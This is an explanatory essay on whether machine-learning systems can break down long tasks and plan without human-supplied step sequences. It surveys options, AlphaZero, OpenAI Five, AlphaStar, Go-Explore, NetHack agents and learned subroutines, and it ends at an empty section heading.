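# Can machine-learning systems break down tasks and plan without a human-made sequence of steps?

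## What the question asks, and where people can supply the sequence

Long-horizon planning is choosing actions now to reach a result that requires many further actions. AI researchers have worked on it since at least the early 1970s, largely by looking for ways to let a program plan the big steps first, such as "go to the airport", and fill in the small ones later. Task decomposition is dividing a goal into smaller goals that a person or machine can pursue one at a time. A subgoal is an intermediate state worth reaching because it brings the final goal closer.

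Machine-learning systems have completed some very long tasks, but in many of the well-known cases people supplied part of the plan. They rewarded the system for each intermediate step, gave it the big steps as ready-made commands, or wrote the order into its instructions. How much such systems can do without that help depends heavily on what one counts as help, so the kinds of help need sorting out before the evidence can be assessed.

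### Russell's argument

In the interview *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization* (Wiederstein, 2019), Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on artificial intelligence, explained why everyday tasks are hard for machines to plan. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world champion Ke Jie at the board game Go in 2017, could think 60 or more moves ahead, but driving to work takes tens of millions of motor-control decisions. Russell argued that people cope by thinking at dozens of levels of abstraction, from small turns of the steering wheel up to the drive itself, a week's project with colleagues and a whole career. He said machines were "mostly unable" to create such levels or move among them.

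The arithmetic behind "tens of millions" appears in *Life*, a set of keynote slides (Russell, 2012). A human body has about 640 muscles, and Russell allowed each one ten commands a second. That makes 6,400 commands a second, or about 23 million in an hour's drive. On the *Stuart Russell* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he estimated that a five-year doctorate takes about a trillion motor steps, which fits the same rate. The count is crude, since nobody deliberates over a single muscle command. The comparison with Go is also uneven, because a move in Go is already a large unit. A robot that had to pick up the stone and set it down would need thousands of motor commands for each move. Part of the gap between 60 and tens of millions therefore exists because AlphaGo's programmers gave it whole moves to choose from.

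A system can finish a long, hard task without breaking it down, so success alone does not show that it did. Russell also said on the podcast that researchers had expected a Go program to need to play as people do, by dividing the board into weakly connected sub-games. AlphaGo won without doing so, through very good judgement of positions and a very selective search, which Russell found "a little bit disappointing".

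His claim was about the machines of its time. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, still listed decision-making over long timescales among the areas that needed conceptual breakthroughs, and that essay too came before most of the systems people now use for long tasks. The claim states the problem well, but whether it still describes the machines is an empirical question.

### Three abilities in one journey

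*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) describes a traveller who decides to go to a distant city. The traveller chooses whether to fly or drive, then whether to take a taxi. Calling the taxi breaks down further into finding a telephone, dialling digits and contracting the muscles that lift the receiver. Such a trip requires three different abilities, and a machine can have one without the others.

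The traveller has to think of "take a taxi to the airport" as one action, although it consists of many movements. Handling a long run of small actions as one unit is called temporal abstraction. The traveller must also combine parts she learned separately. If she has taken taxis at home and flights from other airports, she does not have to learn the trip from scratch, even if she has never taken this taxi followed by this flight. Psychologists and computer scientists call success with such new combinations compositional generalisation. It works best when the parts are self-contained. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), an overview of the field, calls a part modular if an agent can reuse it regardless of exactly how it was solved.

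Planning also involves sequencing the steps. A traveller has to get a passport before the flight and pack before the taxi comes. Someone who can do every part of the journey may still fail by doing the parts in an order that doesn't work.

Other people can take over any of these. A travel agent who prints an itinerary has supplied the order and most of the division into parts, leaving the traveller to carry them out. If she arrives, we know that she can follow an itinerary, but we have learned little about whether she could have written one.

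### What an option is

Much of the research on this problem uses reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error on a reward signal. At each time step the learning program, or agent, receives the current state of its environment and picks an action. It gets back a new state and a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum

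r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Distant goals suffer badly under this arrangement. With γ at 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.00004 of its face value. An agent that acts at random will also seldom stumble on a goal that far off, and if it does, it has a thousand actions to choose from in deciding which of them deserved the credit.

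Sutton and colleagues proposed the option as a remedy. An option is a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩:

- I, the start set, contains the states in which the agent may begin the option.
- π is the policy that the agent follows while the option runs.
- β gives, for each state, the probability that the option stops there.

Their example is an option for opening a door. Its start set is the states where a door is present, its policy covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and its stopping condition is met when the door is open. The agent picks the option as it would pick a single action, follows π step by step, and after each step stops or continues according to β. Once the option stops, the agent picks another. An ordinary action is an option that always stops after one step, so an agent can combine single actions and longer options in one plan.

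Under this definition, an agent can run option *a* and then option *b* only if *a* stops in a state in *b*'s start set. A plan made of options is workable when every consecutive pair meets that condition.

A person can supply the triple. One example in the 1999 paper is a handcrafted routine that a mobile robot uses to dock at its battery charger. An agent can also learn its own options, which is a separate research programme that Klissarov and colleagues survey. The agent's behaviour may look equally well organised from outside whether it learned its options or a programmer wrote them.

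### Why subgoals save so much, and what the saving depends on

If a task takes 12 steps and offers 10 actions at each step, there are a trillion possible sequences. A program that tried a million of them every second would need more than eleven days to try them all.

Now suppose the program knows three subgoals, spaced four steps apart, the third being the goal itself. Each leg has 10⁴ possible sequences. The program can finish one leg before it starts the next, so the counts add instead of multiplying, and the total is 3 × 10⁴, or 30,000 sequences. At the same speed, checking them takes 0.03 seconds. In general, with *b* actions, *d* steps and *k* equally spaced subgoals, the count falls from bᵈ to k × b^(d/k). *The value of abstraction* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2019) also explains that each further step into the future multiplies the number of plans to evaluate.

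The whole reduction, a factor of about 33 million, comes from knowing which two intermediate states to aim for and which comes first. Dividing the task into legs doesn't shrink the search by itself. If the program still works in four-step legs but doesn't know the subgoals, the first leg can end in up to 10⁴ places, any of which might be the right one. From each of them the second leg can end in 10⁴ more, and so can the third, which brings the total back to 10¹². Knowing the order rules out only one alternative in this example, because two states have only two possible orders, but ten intermediate subgoals can be arranged in more than 3.6 million ways.

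These figures exaggerate the total amount of search needed without subgoals. Different sequences often lead to the same state, and a program that evaluates its options well can discard most lines early, as AlphaGo did. The figures also exaggerate the benefit of decomposition, because they assume that any way of reaching one subgoal leaves the next within reach. A traveller can get to the airport on time but be unable to fly because she left her passport in a locked office. In his slides, Russell discusses this assumption, called the downward refinement property, under which every high-level plan that appears to succeed has some detailed version that does. He cites Bacchus and Yang's 1991 verdict that it is naive to expect this in general, and then a theorem from his own group that it always holds if the program's descriptions of its high-level actions are true. Writing true descriptions is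 itself difficult. Without them, hierarchical search failed to finish a 90-step problem in a simulated warehouse within 10,000 seconds, as did plain search.

Bad subgoals can leave an agent worse off than having none. Klissarov and colleagues point out that an agent can always express the best possible policy in single actions, so decomposition is never strictly necessary, and that an agent restricted to a fixed set of options may be unable to follow that policy. In their example, a robot with a ready-made skill for opening doors meets a stuck door that needs an odd push and a jiggle. The skill fails, but a slower learner working with individual movements might have opened the door.

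### Knowledge in the problem itself

Useful subgoals and large actions are valuable information, and somebody or something has to provide them. Konidaris (2019), in *On the necessity of abstraction*, argues that people often provide them without noticing. His example is AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess in about four hours by playing against itself, with no specialist chess knowledge. Konidaris still finds human knowledge in how the problem was formulated. AlphaZero received the board as an 8 × 8 array in which each square was empty or held one of six types of piece in one of two colours, and its actions were the legal moves.

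A general-purpose robot playing chess would have only camera images and motors. The same position looks different from different angles and with different chess sets, and the robot would have to work out for itself that the lighting is irrelevant and that "pawn from e2 to e4" is a sensible unit of action. Konidaris argues that an agent needs rich senses and fine motor control to handle many kinds of problem, yet many problems are feasible to solve only in a simplified form made for that problem. A generally intelligent agent must therefore be able to build the simplified form itself.

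Konidaris argues by comparing two cases and reports no experiment that settles the question. The comparison is persuasive that AlphaZero did not have to form its own abstraction of the game. It does not follow that people gave AlphaZero a plan, because a list of legal moves contains no order in which to play them. People supplied the abstraction but not the sequence, which is a good reason to consider the two separately when judging any system. Konidaris also concedes that deep neural networks have learned Atari video games directly from pixels, and he thinks they probably succeeded in part by forming their own abstractions of the screen.

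### Where the order can come from

Human-engineered sequencing means any order of steps that people supply. Locating it in systems built on language models requires a few more terms. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop, in which it acts, receives the result and acts again. The harness is the software that gives the model observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. Before it answers or acts, the model may also write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, which often contains something that looks like a plan.

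People can supply some or all of the order in at least eight places.

- The search procedure. Programmers may build in a routine that simulates possible futures and compares them. This gives the system a way of finding sequences, and no particular sequence.
- Rewards. A milestone reward pays the agent for each intermediate step that people know leads to the goal. If a game pays for wood, then for a table, then for a pickaxe, the designers have published the plan in the pay scale.
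- The curriculum, meaning the order in which the system meets its training tasks. An agent that has practised each stage just before the stage that needs it has had the route laid out for it.
- Demonstrations. A recording of a person completing the task contains a working order from beginning to end.
- Labelled subtasks, where people have also cut the recordings up and named the pieces, so that the system does not even have to find the joints.
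- The action library. Ready-made commands such as "go to the forest" do the abstraction in advance. The order may remain open.
- The prompt, the written instructions a language model receives. It can state a goal and stop there, or it can set out twelve numbered steps.
- The harness. It can keep a list of subgoals, refuse to move on until the current one is complete, or call a separate route-finding program. Some harnesses also perform compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary so that the model can continue, and a template for that summary can steer the model towards certain goals.

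The amount of help varies greatly within each of these, and a single program can combine steps written by a person with choices it learns. Russell shows one in which simulated peasants must gather ten units of gold and ten of wood. A person wrote the routine for wood, which is to choose a forest, go there, take the wood, return to base and drop it off. The agent learned the rest, which was whether to fetch wood or gold next, which forest to visit and which way to step. An observer would see the peasants carry out a five-part plan, but the order of the five parts was written into the code.

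So the absence of human help in one place is only weak evidence that a system planned on its own. A team may truthfully report that it used no milestone rewards even though its system learned from thousands of human recordings. Similarly, when a model writes a plan in its chain of thought, that is some evidence that the plan is its own, but the model may be copying the layout of a worked example in its prompt.

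### Guides that a model has read

Language models raise a problem that the list above does not settle. Their training text includes step-by-step instructions written by people, such as game walkthroughs, recipes, repair manuals and programming tutorials. A model that finishes a game such as Pokémon may therefore have been trained on instructions for finishing it.

Training a model on a walkthrough can be seen as another way for people to supply the sequence, because a walkthrough lists subgoals in the right order. By the arithmetic above, a model that has learned one faces 30,000 sequences, while a newcomer faces a trillion. The saving is the same whether the subgoals came from a reward, a prompt or a web page in the training data.

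The opposing answer is that the walkthrough is ordinary knowledge, since nobody wrote it for the machine or attached it to the test. A traveller who has read a guidebook still plans her own trip. In the interview with getAbstract, Russell himself listed among the missing breakthroughs systems that use what they already know instead of always learning from scratch, so it would be odd to disqualify a system for doing that. Klissarov and colleagues similarly count large pretrained models as one of three sources from which an agent can discover temporal structure, along with its own experience and stored data sets. Even with a guide, the model still has to recognise where it is, match that to the text, and recover from events the guide's writer did not foresee.

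Both answers seem right, for different purposes. An employer who wants a routine job done has no reason to care whether the agent remembered the order or worked it out. But a task with a published guide is unsuitable for testing whether a system can find an order that nobody has written down. Many cases fall between remembering an order and working it out. The fact that keys open doors covers only one step, which the model must still link to others, whereas instructions to fetch the key from the cellar of the third house before talking to the guard give it the route.

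It is fairest to record a model's prior knowledge, meaning what it learned about a task from its training data, separately from help that people built into the particular system. Outsiders can rarely inspect that data, so experimenters change the task instead. They replace its meaningful names with random strings, producing an "obfuscated task", or invent a game for which no guide exists.

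## Game players trained by reinforcement learning: Go, Dota 2, StarCraft II, Montezuma's Revenge and NetHack

Between 2016 and 2019, learning programs beat leading professionals at Go and Dota 2 and reached the top league of StarCraft II. AI has advanced a lot since then, but these systems remain useful because their developers published so much about how they built them. Readers can check what the developers put in at most of the places where people can supply a sequence of steps.

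### Go: a learned guide for a hand-designed search

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first studied millions of positions from human games. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) describes how AlphaGo's successors learned without human games. AlphaGo Zero received only the rules, started by playing random moves against itself, and went on to beat the version that had beaten Lee by 100 games to none. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, with a reward of plus one for a win, zero for a draw and minus one for a loss. Neither program received a reward for reaching a good position. Apart from the rules and the board format, the main human contribution was the search procedure.

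The work divides as follows. A neural network takes in a board position and gives two outputs: a probability P for each legal move, which serves as a first guess at what to play, and a value between −1 and 1, which estimates who will win. The search, which programmers wrote by hand, uses both to build a tree of possible continuations. Starting from the current position it walks down the tree, at each point taking the move *a* with the highest

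Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

where Q(a) is the average value of the positions it has reached through that move, n(a) is how often it has tried the move, N is the number of tries from that position altogether, and c is a constant. A move that the network likes gets early attention. The bonus shrinks with every try, so a move that keeps leading to bad positions drops out. When the walk reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages for every move along the path. AlphaGo Zero did this 1,600 times per move in training and favoured the moves it had tried most. Training then adjusted the network to predict both the search's choices and the eventual winner, which gave the next search better guesses to start from.

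In its 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind measured how much the neural network and the search each contributed. The full program rated 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. Without search, the network rated 3,055, about the level of the first AlphaGo, which had used search to beat the European champion Fan Hui. So the network had learned to play Go very well through training, but the program still needed to look ahead to play at its best.

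Neither AlphaZero's neural network nor its tree search contains a subgoal. AlphaZero plans by comparing possible futures before it acts, but it does so one move at a time and without temporal abstraction. Two features of Go make this practical. First, the program can simulate the game perfectly. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student working on robot arms, told Quanta Magazine that this was true of all these results. Second, every game has a winner, so even two copies of a program that move at random produce a result to learn from.

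### Dota 2: 20,000 decisions without a search

In Dota 2, two teams of five players, each controlling one hero, gather gold and try to destroy the main building in the enemy's base. OpenAI's system, OpenAI Five, beat the world champions, Team OG, by two games to none in April 2019. A game lasts about 45 minutes and the system acted on every fourth frame, so it made roughly 20,000 decisions per game. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) compares this with about 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go.

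Each hero was controlled by its own copy of one network. Most of the network was a single LSTM, a layer that carries memory from one step to the next. At every step the network took in about 16,000 values describing the game and output one action. It had no tree search, no list of subgoals, and no upper level that assigned tasks to a lower one. The only explicit lookahead came before the match, when a separate program picked heroes by comparing the chances of winning that the network predicted for each possible line-up.

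People restricted the game and scripted some of OpenAI Five's other decisions. It played 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and its developers removed a few items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written scripts decided the order in which a hero improved its abilities and bought its items, and they also controlled the courier that carries items from the shop. The item script was a sequence of steps that set which item to build first and which to build next. Berner and colleagues thought the agent could eventually have done better without the scripts, but it reached superhuman play while still using them.

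The designers also used reward shaping, which adds smaller, earlier rewards to the main one. Each member of the team received 5 for a win, 6 for destroying a barracks, and between 2.25 and 4.5 for destroying a tower, depending on its tier. A hero earned 0.006 for each unit of gold, lost 1 for dying, and lost 0.15 for every second it spent in the wrong part of the map. Since Dota's rules protect the inner towers until the outer ones fall, the rewards for destroying buildings come in order along the route to the enemy base. The agent still had to learn how to win the fights needed to destroy a tower.

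Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that shaping can leave the best policy unchanged. Designers give each state *s* a number Φ(s) for how promising it looks, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step from *s* to *s′*. If Φ is zero at the end of the game, the discounted added rewards cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, which is the same whatever the agent does. An agent therefore gains nothing from them by advancing and then retreating. OpenAI followed this scheme only loosely. For instance, a hero kept its reward for gold even after spending or losing the gold, so the added rewards didn't cancel and the guarantee didn't apply.

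Training an agent to play Dota 2 turned out not to require a human-made curriculum. OpenAI added features of the game bit by bit over the ten months it trained its first agent, but a second agent, trained from scratch on the final version for two months, won over 98% of its games against the first.

### Did practice replace planning?

OpenAI Five may show that long-range behaviour can develop in a network with no built-in hierarchy. But the system may not have needed a hierarchy, or perhaps even planning, because it received such frequent rewards and had so much practice.

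The most useful evidence comes from a small experiment in which Berner and colleagues removed the intermediate rewards and rewarded the agent only for winning or losing. They also lengthened the period over which the agent counted future rewards from three minutes to an hour, but kept the other settings the same, so the agent still had scripts to buy its items. On the TrueSkill scale, where a lead of about 8.3 points means winning 80% of games, the agent reached 155, compared with about 100 for a hand-coded bot that could defeat beginners and 254 for the version that beat OG. It learned much more slowly and played the opening less well, but it did learn to coordinate fights near the end. The intermediate rewards were therefore not strictly necessary for competent play. Nobody ran the experiment at full scale, so it is unknown whether they were necessary for champion-level play.

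A second experiment varied the agent's horizon, a measure of how far ahead training takes rewards into account. The horizon is H = T/(1 − γ), where T is the 0.133 seconds of game time between decisions and γ is the discount factor. The team started from an agent with a three-minute horizon and continued training it with different horizons. Longer horizons gave better play, up to the longest tested, 6 to 12 minutes. Twelve minutes is about 5,400 decisions. A player that only reacted to the next few seconds should have gained little from longer horizons.

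The network's memory also seems to have held information about what was coming. The team trained small separate networks to predict from that memory whether a hero would soon help destroy a particular building. In the first game against OG, the prediction for two heroes attacking a tower rose, then fell to zero when the human players chased them away. Training these predictors did not change the main network, so the information was already in it. This is weaker evidence of planning than it may seem, though, because an experienced spectator could make the same predictions without intending to act on them.

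*Thoughts on Esport AIs*, a blog post about an earlier version of the system that played 180 years of Dota a day, explains the second reading well. It argues that the network could follow plans but the training process had done the planning, much as evolution gives an animal useful behaviour that the animal doesn't understand. The post predicted that if the public got access, somebody would find a strange strategy that beat the system. OpenAI opened the final version to the public for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games, although opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won. Twenty-nine teams beat it, winning 42 games in total. These losses give the prediction some support, but less than the post's argument would lead one to expect.

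The two readings are more compatible than they seem. A network that has met almost every kind of situation can win by choosing well in each one, and it may not have planned the orderly campaign that a viewer sees. A win shows that some 20,000 choices fitted together, which is a real achievement. It doesn't show that the network divided the game into parts, or that it could put unfamiliar parts in order, because a match of Dota doesn't require either. Researchers have since looked for planning inside networks directly, which is a better way to settle the question. The sparse-reward experiment removed the intermediate rewards but kept the enormous amount of practice, which is harder to rule out as the explanation for the network's success.

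### StarCraft II: openings taken from human games

The order of actions matters more obviously in StarCraft II than in Dota 2. A player must construct certain buildings before others become available, and the order of the first few dozen constructions, called the build order, largely determines the strategy. A learner that builds at random will hardly ever reach the advanced units.

In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019), Oriol Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind describe how they got round this with human data. Their system, AlphaStar, first learned to imitate human play from nearly a million games. That alone made it better than 84% of active players. Copies of the agent then played one another in a league, with some trained to find weaknesses in the others. DeepMind (2019) reports that the league started only with agents that had already trained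 on human games. The league produced an agent that ranked above 99.8% of ranked players.

AlphaStar continued to use human games after the imitation stage. During training, it received a build order sampled from a human game as an extra input and earned additional reward for keeping close to it. Berner and colleagues note that OpenAI hard-coded purchases in their own system, while AlphaStar handled the comparable decisions using statistics from human replays. Both systems therefore relied on human-made sequences, though AlphaStar's came in through training rather than fixed rules.

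Vinyals and colleagues also ran ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time to measure its contribution. Agents trained without any human data were far weaker than the full system, and the team described its use of that data as critical to good results with reinforcement learning. Most of the agent's climb through the human rankings also came from imitation, before it had learned anything by trial and error, although percentiles overstate how much imitation achieved because the last part of the climb is the hardest. AlphaStar is therefore poor evidence that a system can discover a workable order of construction from nothing, though it is better evidence that a system can learn to carry on from human openings against opponents who interfere.

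### Montezuma's Revenge: when no reward arrives

Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game from 1984, has no opponent, so a game can end without a winner. To score any points, the player must climb down ladders, jump to a rope, avoid a rolling skull and climb to a key, all in the first room. DeepMind's DQN, which learned to play many Atari games well from pixels, scored zero on it.

Random exploration fails here because the player almost never reaches the key. If the route had six hazards and a random player survived each one 10% of the time, it would get through all six about once in a million attempts. Until it reaches the key, the learner has no reward to learn from, and every failure sends it back to the start.

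Adrien Ecoffet, Joost Huizinga and colleagues published a remedy called Go-Explore in 2019. The program keeps an archive of places it has reached. It sorts game screens into "cells" by shrinking each image to a coarse grid with a few shades of grey, so that similar-looking screens count as the same place. For each cell, it stores a saved copy of the game and the actions that led there. It then picks a cell, preferring ones it has seldom visited, loads the saved game, and takes random actions from that point. It adds new cells to the archive and replaces the stored route to an old cell when it finds a better one. With the made-up hazards above, the program needs about ten tries at each, or sixty in total, because it never has to repeat a hazard it has already passed. Good subgoals would reduce the number of tries in the same way, but here no one has told the program what the subgoals are.

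This first phase yielded only recordings of actions that work in that exact game. In a second phase, the experimenters added random variation and trained a network on the best recordings to reach the same scores.

Go-Explore averaged over 43,000 points without specific knowledge of the game, nearly four times the previous best. When the team defined cells by the character's position, the room, the level and the keys it held, the average rose to over 650,000. This fifteenfold gain came from people choosing better which differences between situations matter, since no one had added a sequence of steps. That choice is abstraction in Konidaris's sense.

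Loading saved games also helps substantially, and a robot can't return to an earlier state in this way. A later version of Go-Explore trained a network to travel back to a chosen cell without loading a saved game. Even so, Go-Explore is the clearest case among these systems of a program finding a long, workable sequence of steps that nobody had given it, which it did by remembering where it had been. *Thoughts on Esport AIs* mentions Montezuma's Revenge to explain why OpenAI had resorted to shaped rewards, varied starting states and fixed item orders in Dota 2, each of which spares the learner a search of this kind.

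### NetHack: the hand-written bots win

Such an archive is much less useful in NetHack, which generates a new dungeon for each game. The player must go down more than 50 levels, fetch an amulet and bring it back to the surface. Successful games take tens of thousands of turns or more, and death is permanent.

In 2021 the NeurIPS machine-learning conference hosted a NetHack competition between learned agents and hand-written programs, which attracted 631 submissions. *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (2022), the organisers' account, reports that hand-written bots took the top three places, and that the best of them had a median score nearly three times that of the best neural entry. The best neural entry also relied heavily on hand-written methods. In *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023) give a ratio of over four, perhaps because they counted only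 purely neural agents.

According to *LuckyMera* (2023), a paper on a later NetHack framework, the winner, AutoAscend, has a set of high-level strategies, each covering several actions, and chooses among them by priority. People wrote both the strategies and the rule for ordering them. Piterbarg and colleagues modified AutoAscend to record which strategy it was following at each moment, then trained neural networks on the recordings. They studied the value of an action hierarchy, better network designs, and combining imitation with reinforcement learning. Their best agent's median score was 127% higher than that of earlier neural agents when it learned from recordings alone, and 25% higher when it could also learn by playing. It still scored below the best hand-written bots, and they found that scaling up would not close the gap.

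### NetHack: language models with and without ready-made skills

Language models are trained on text that includes decades of writing about NetHack. Even so, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) found that models struggled with the harder games in *BALROG*, a benchmark of six kinds of game. BALROG's progress score for NetHack is the percentage of human players who went on to win after getting as far as the agent did, measured by deepest dungeon level and highest experience level. A score of 20% therefore doesn't mean that the agent covered a fifth of the route or would have won one game in five.

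In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) wrote 78 skills as short programs, such as exploring a level, fighting at close range or leaving a shop, and let models choose the order in which to use them. Fourteen models averaged 0.69% progress when they chose individual key commands and 1.98% when they used the skills. GPT-5 reached the fourth dungeon level in 84% of games with skills and 3% without. Models also needed about a fifth as many calls per game with skills, because one decision could carry out several key commands.

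The skills also helped the models learn. After the same number of training updates, two small models gained about seven times as many dungeon levels with skills as without. The comparison somewhat favours the skills, because one decision with a skill can cover many moves and so gives the model more experience of the game. Even so, the results suggest that temporal abstraction is relevant to systems that learn. Cupiał and colleagues say their agents came nowhere near finishing the game. The ready-made skills helped with the early levels but left most of the strategic problem unsolved.

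Models that had both skills and single commands did nearly as well, averaging 1.88%, and could get out of trouble that the library's programmers had not foreseen. In one game, GPT-5 was caught in a vault, where a guard wanted it to drop its gold. The library had no skill for that. After several useless calls, the model made a short sequence of its own. It dropped the gold with basic commands, walked out along the exit corridor, and went back to using the exploration skill.

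The latest scores are much higher, but they are for the best episodes, whereas the figures above are averages. Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *PRO-LONG* that the best episode on BALROG's public leaderboard scored 20.61%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played it with no tools and only the last 16 observations. They placed an older model, GPT-5.6, in a coding agent that wrote every observation and action to a log, which the model could search with code. Its best first attempt scored 25.66%. They then let it play five games in a row, keeping the log throughout, and the best of these series reached 40.8%. Averaged over ten series, the best of the five games scored 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it.

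The log contains no strategy or order of steps, so the gain came from the model's use of its own history. However, none of these runs won, and some of the improvement may come from knowing one particular dungeon better, because all five games in a series used the same random seed. Go-Explore benefited from a fixed game in much the same way.

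## Experiments in which systems learn their own subroutines

Cupiał and colleagues wrote their NetHack skills by hand. Researchers have tried for decades to build learners that form their own skills. The recurring difficulty is that a learner has little incentive to keep long skills if it can manage without them.

### Option-critic and the collapse of options

Most early work on the problem looked for useful subgoals and then trained a separate policy to reach each one. Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, dropped the subgoals. In their method, the experimenter chooses only the number of subroutines, called options. Training then jointly adjusts how each option acts, when it stops, and how the agent picks the next one, to raise the expected reward. The method assumes that any option can start in any state instead of learning where each one can start, which Bacon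 and colleagues thought was perhaps its biggest limitation.

The stopping rule works by comparison. Suppose the agent arrives in state *s* while it is running option ω. Q(s, ω) is the reward it can expect if it carries on with ω, and V(s) is the reward it can expect if it picks an option afresh. The difference,

A(s, ω) = Q(s, ω) − V(s)

is the advantage of carrying on. Where the advantage is positive, training makes ω less likely to stop in *s*. Where it is negative, training makes ω more likely to stop there.

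In early experiments in a small maze of four rooms, the learned options tended to stop near the doorways, which a person would probably have picked as subgoals. When the experimenters moved the goal after 1,000 episodes, the agent recovered faster than two learners that used single actions. With eight options, the method also beat the original DQN on three of four Atari games.

But if the agent always picks the best option, V(s) equals the highest Q(s, ω), so no option can have a positive advantage under this formula. Whenever another option looks slightly better, perhaps only because of an estimation error, training makes the current one more likely to stop, and no equally strong effect makes it less likely to stop. Bacon and colleagues found that their options became shorter over time, which they expected because an agent never strictly needs options. To counter this, they added 0.01 to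 the advantage, so that training lengthens an option whose value is within 0.01 of the best.

Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) showed in *When Waiting is not an Option* that options can shrink to a single step. Without a correction, the probability of an option stopping at each step quickly rose to 100% in their Atari games, which made every option equivalent to an ordinary action.

Their own correction subtracts a penalty, η, from the agent's reward each time it switches options. If an option continues with probability κ at each step, the penalty is (1 − γκ)η per step. With γ at 0.99, that is the full η for a one-step option and about 11% of η for an option with κ at 0.9. In Amidar, a game played on a grid of paths, the agent then kept one option going along a path and switched at the intersections. In another game, Hero, a penalty of 0.02 raised the score from 2,625 to 20,100, although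 a different setting of the same method scored zero, so a person has to choose the penalty well. The penalty contains no subgoals and therefore gives the agent much less help than a milestone reward, but it builds in the assumption that long routines are worth having.

Options can also collapse in the opposite direction, with one option solving the entire task and the others going unused. This can happen because the policy inside an option may choose any action in any state. A penalty for switching options makes it more likely, because an agent that never switches avoids the penalty. With either kind of collapse, the agent may still score well.

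### Why hierarchy helped, when it did

Some two-level learners avoided collapse and clearly beat learners with one level. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) investigated why. They used four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot had to walk round a U-shaped corridor, push an obstacle out of its way, or push a small block to a target. In the best two-level learner, an upper policy set a new target position every ten steps and a lower policy learned to walk there. Ordinary one-level learners made almost no progress on these tasks.

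One plausible explanation was that hierarchy makes learning easier, because the upper policy makes fewer and more meaningful decisions. The other was that it simply produces better experience to learn from, because a robot that heads for the far side of a room covers more ground than one that moves its joints at random.

To test how much of the benefit of hierarchy came from exploration, Nachum and colleagues trained a "shadow" agent with no hierarchy and took 30% of its training data from the experience of a two-level agent. As long as the shadow agent learned from rewards summed over several steps, it did about as well as the two-level agent on three tasks and slightly worse on the corridor task. Most of the benefit of hierarchy had therefore come from exploration.

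The team then tried to produce the same exploration without a hierarchy. In one version, they trained five ordinary agents and let a randomly chosen one act for several steps at a time. In another, they alternated between an agent that sought reward and an agent that headed for random positions. Each version matched the two-level learner on three of the four tasks.

A two-level system may therefore beat a one-level system without gaining much from dividing the task. But this result is limited in scope. Nachum and colleagues fixed how long each upper-level decision lasted and defined the targets as positions on the floor, so the systems did not have to learn what counts as a subgoal. They also did not test whether skills carried over to new tasks, where self-contained parts should be most useful.

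Both studies date from a period when most learners of this kind were trained from scratch, whereas developers now usually begin with a network that has already learned to predict a large body of recorded behaviour.

### Two small worlds made of subgoals

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues at Google started from a network trained to predict what other agents do next. They suspected that such a network would already have formed something like options, and that finding these might be easier than creating them through reward.

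The first environment is a 7 × 7 grid with eight coloured squares and four walls in random places. An agent has to step on the colours in a set order, and stepping on a wrong one ends the attempt. The colours come in four fixed pairs, here labelled A, B, C and D, and each pair counts as one subgoal. The training set contains 16 courses of three subgoals each, such as A-C-B. The test course, A-B-C-D-A-B, is twice as long, and none of its steps from one pair to the next appears in training.

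In the second world, a simulated four-legged robot walks across a 4 × 4 field with four coloured squares, and the learner sets the force at each of its eight joints. Here each subgoal is a single colour. The robot trains on courses of three colours and is tested on a course of four, again made entirely of unfamiliar transitions.

The team recorded expert agents completing the training courses. The recordings contained what each agent observed and did, but no rewards or subgoal labels. A network then learned to predict the next action and observation from everything that had happened so far, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. The network was not explicitly trained to identify destinations, but doing so helps it predict actions, because an agent that has taken three steps towards a red square will probably take a fourth.

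### The first test: researchers choose the subgoals

The team first checked whether the network contained information about the current subgoal. They used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict from a weighted sum of a network's internal activations. In the grid world, the probes' accuracy rose from 30% to about 50% around the middle layers, compared with about 25% for random guessing among four subgoals. Some errors were unavoidable because the first few steps of a leg may lead towards several squares. The probes' predictions improved as the agent's destination became clearer.

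A probe can find information that the network never uses. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore went on to change the activations. They froze the network and inserted a "controller" at one layer, which applies the update

e ← e + Ue

where *e* is the list of activations at that layer and U is a table of learned numbers. Each subgoal had its own U. When the controller for blue is on, a network that used to predict what some unknown agent would do behaves like an agent that wants to reach blue. The controllers worked best near the middle of the network. This makes sense if the earlier layers work out the destination and the later ones turn it into movements.

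With these controllers, the frozen network completed the longer, unfamiliar courses at a high rate in both worlds. This is compositional generalisation, because legs that the network had learned in some orders also worked in others. But the researchers had used the true subgoal labels both to train each controller and to switch on the right one at the right time, so the sequence of steps still came from them.

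### The second test: no subgoal labels

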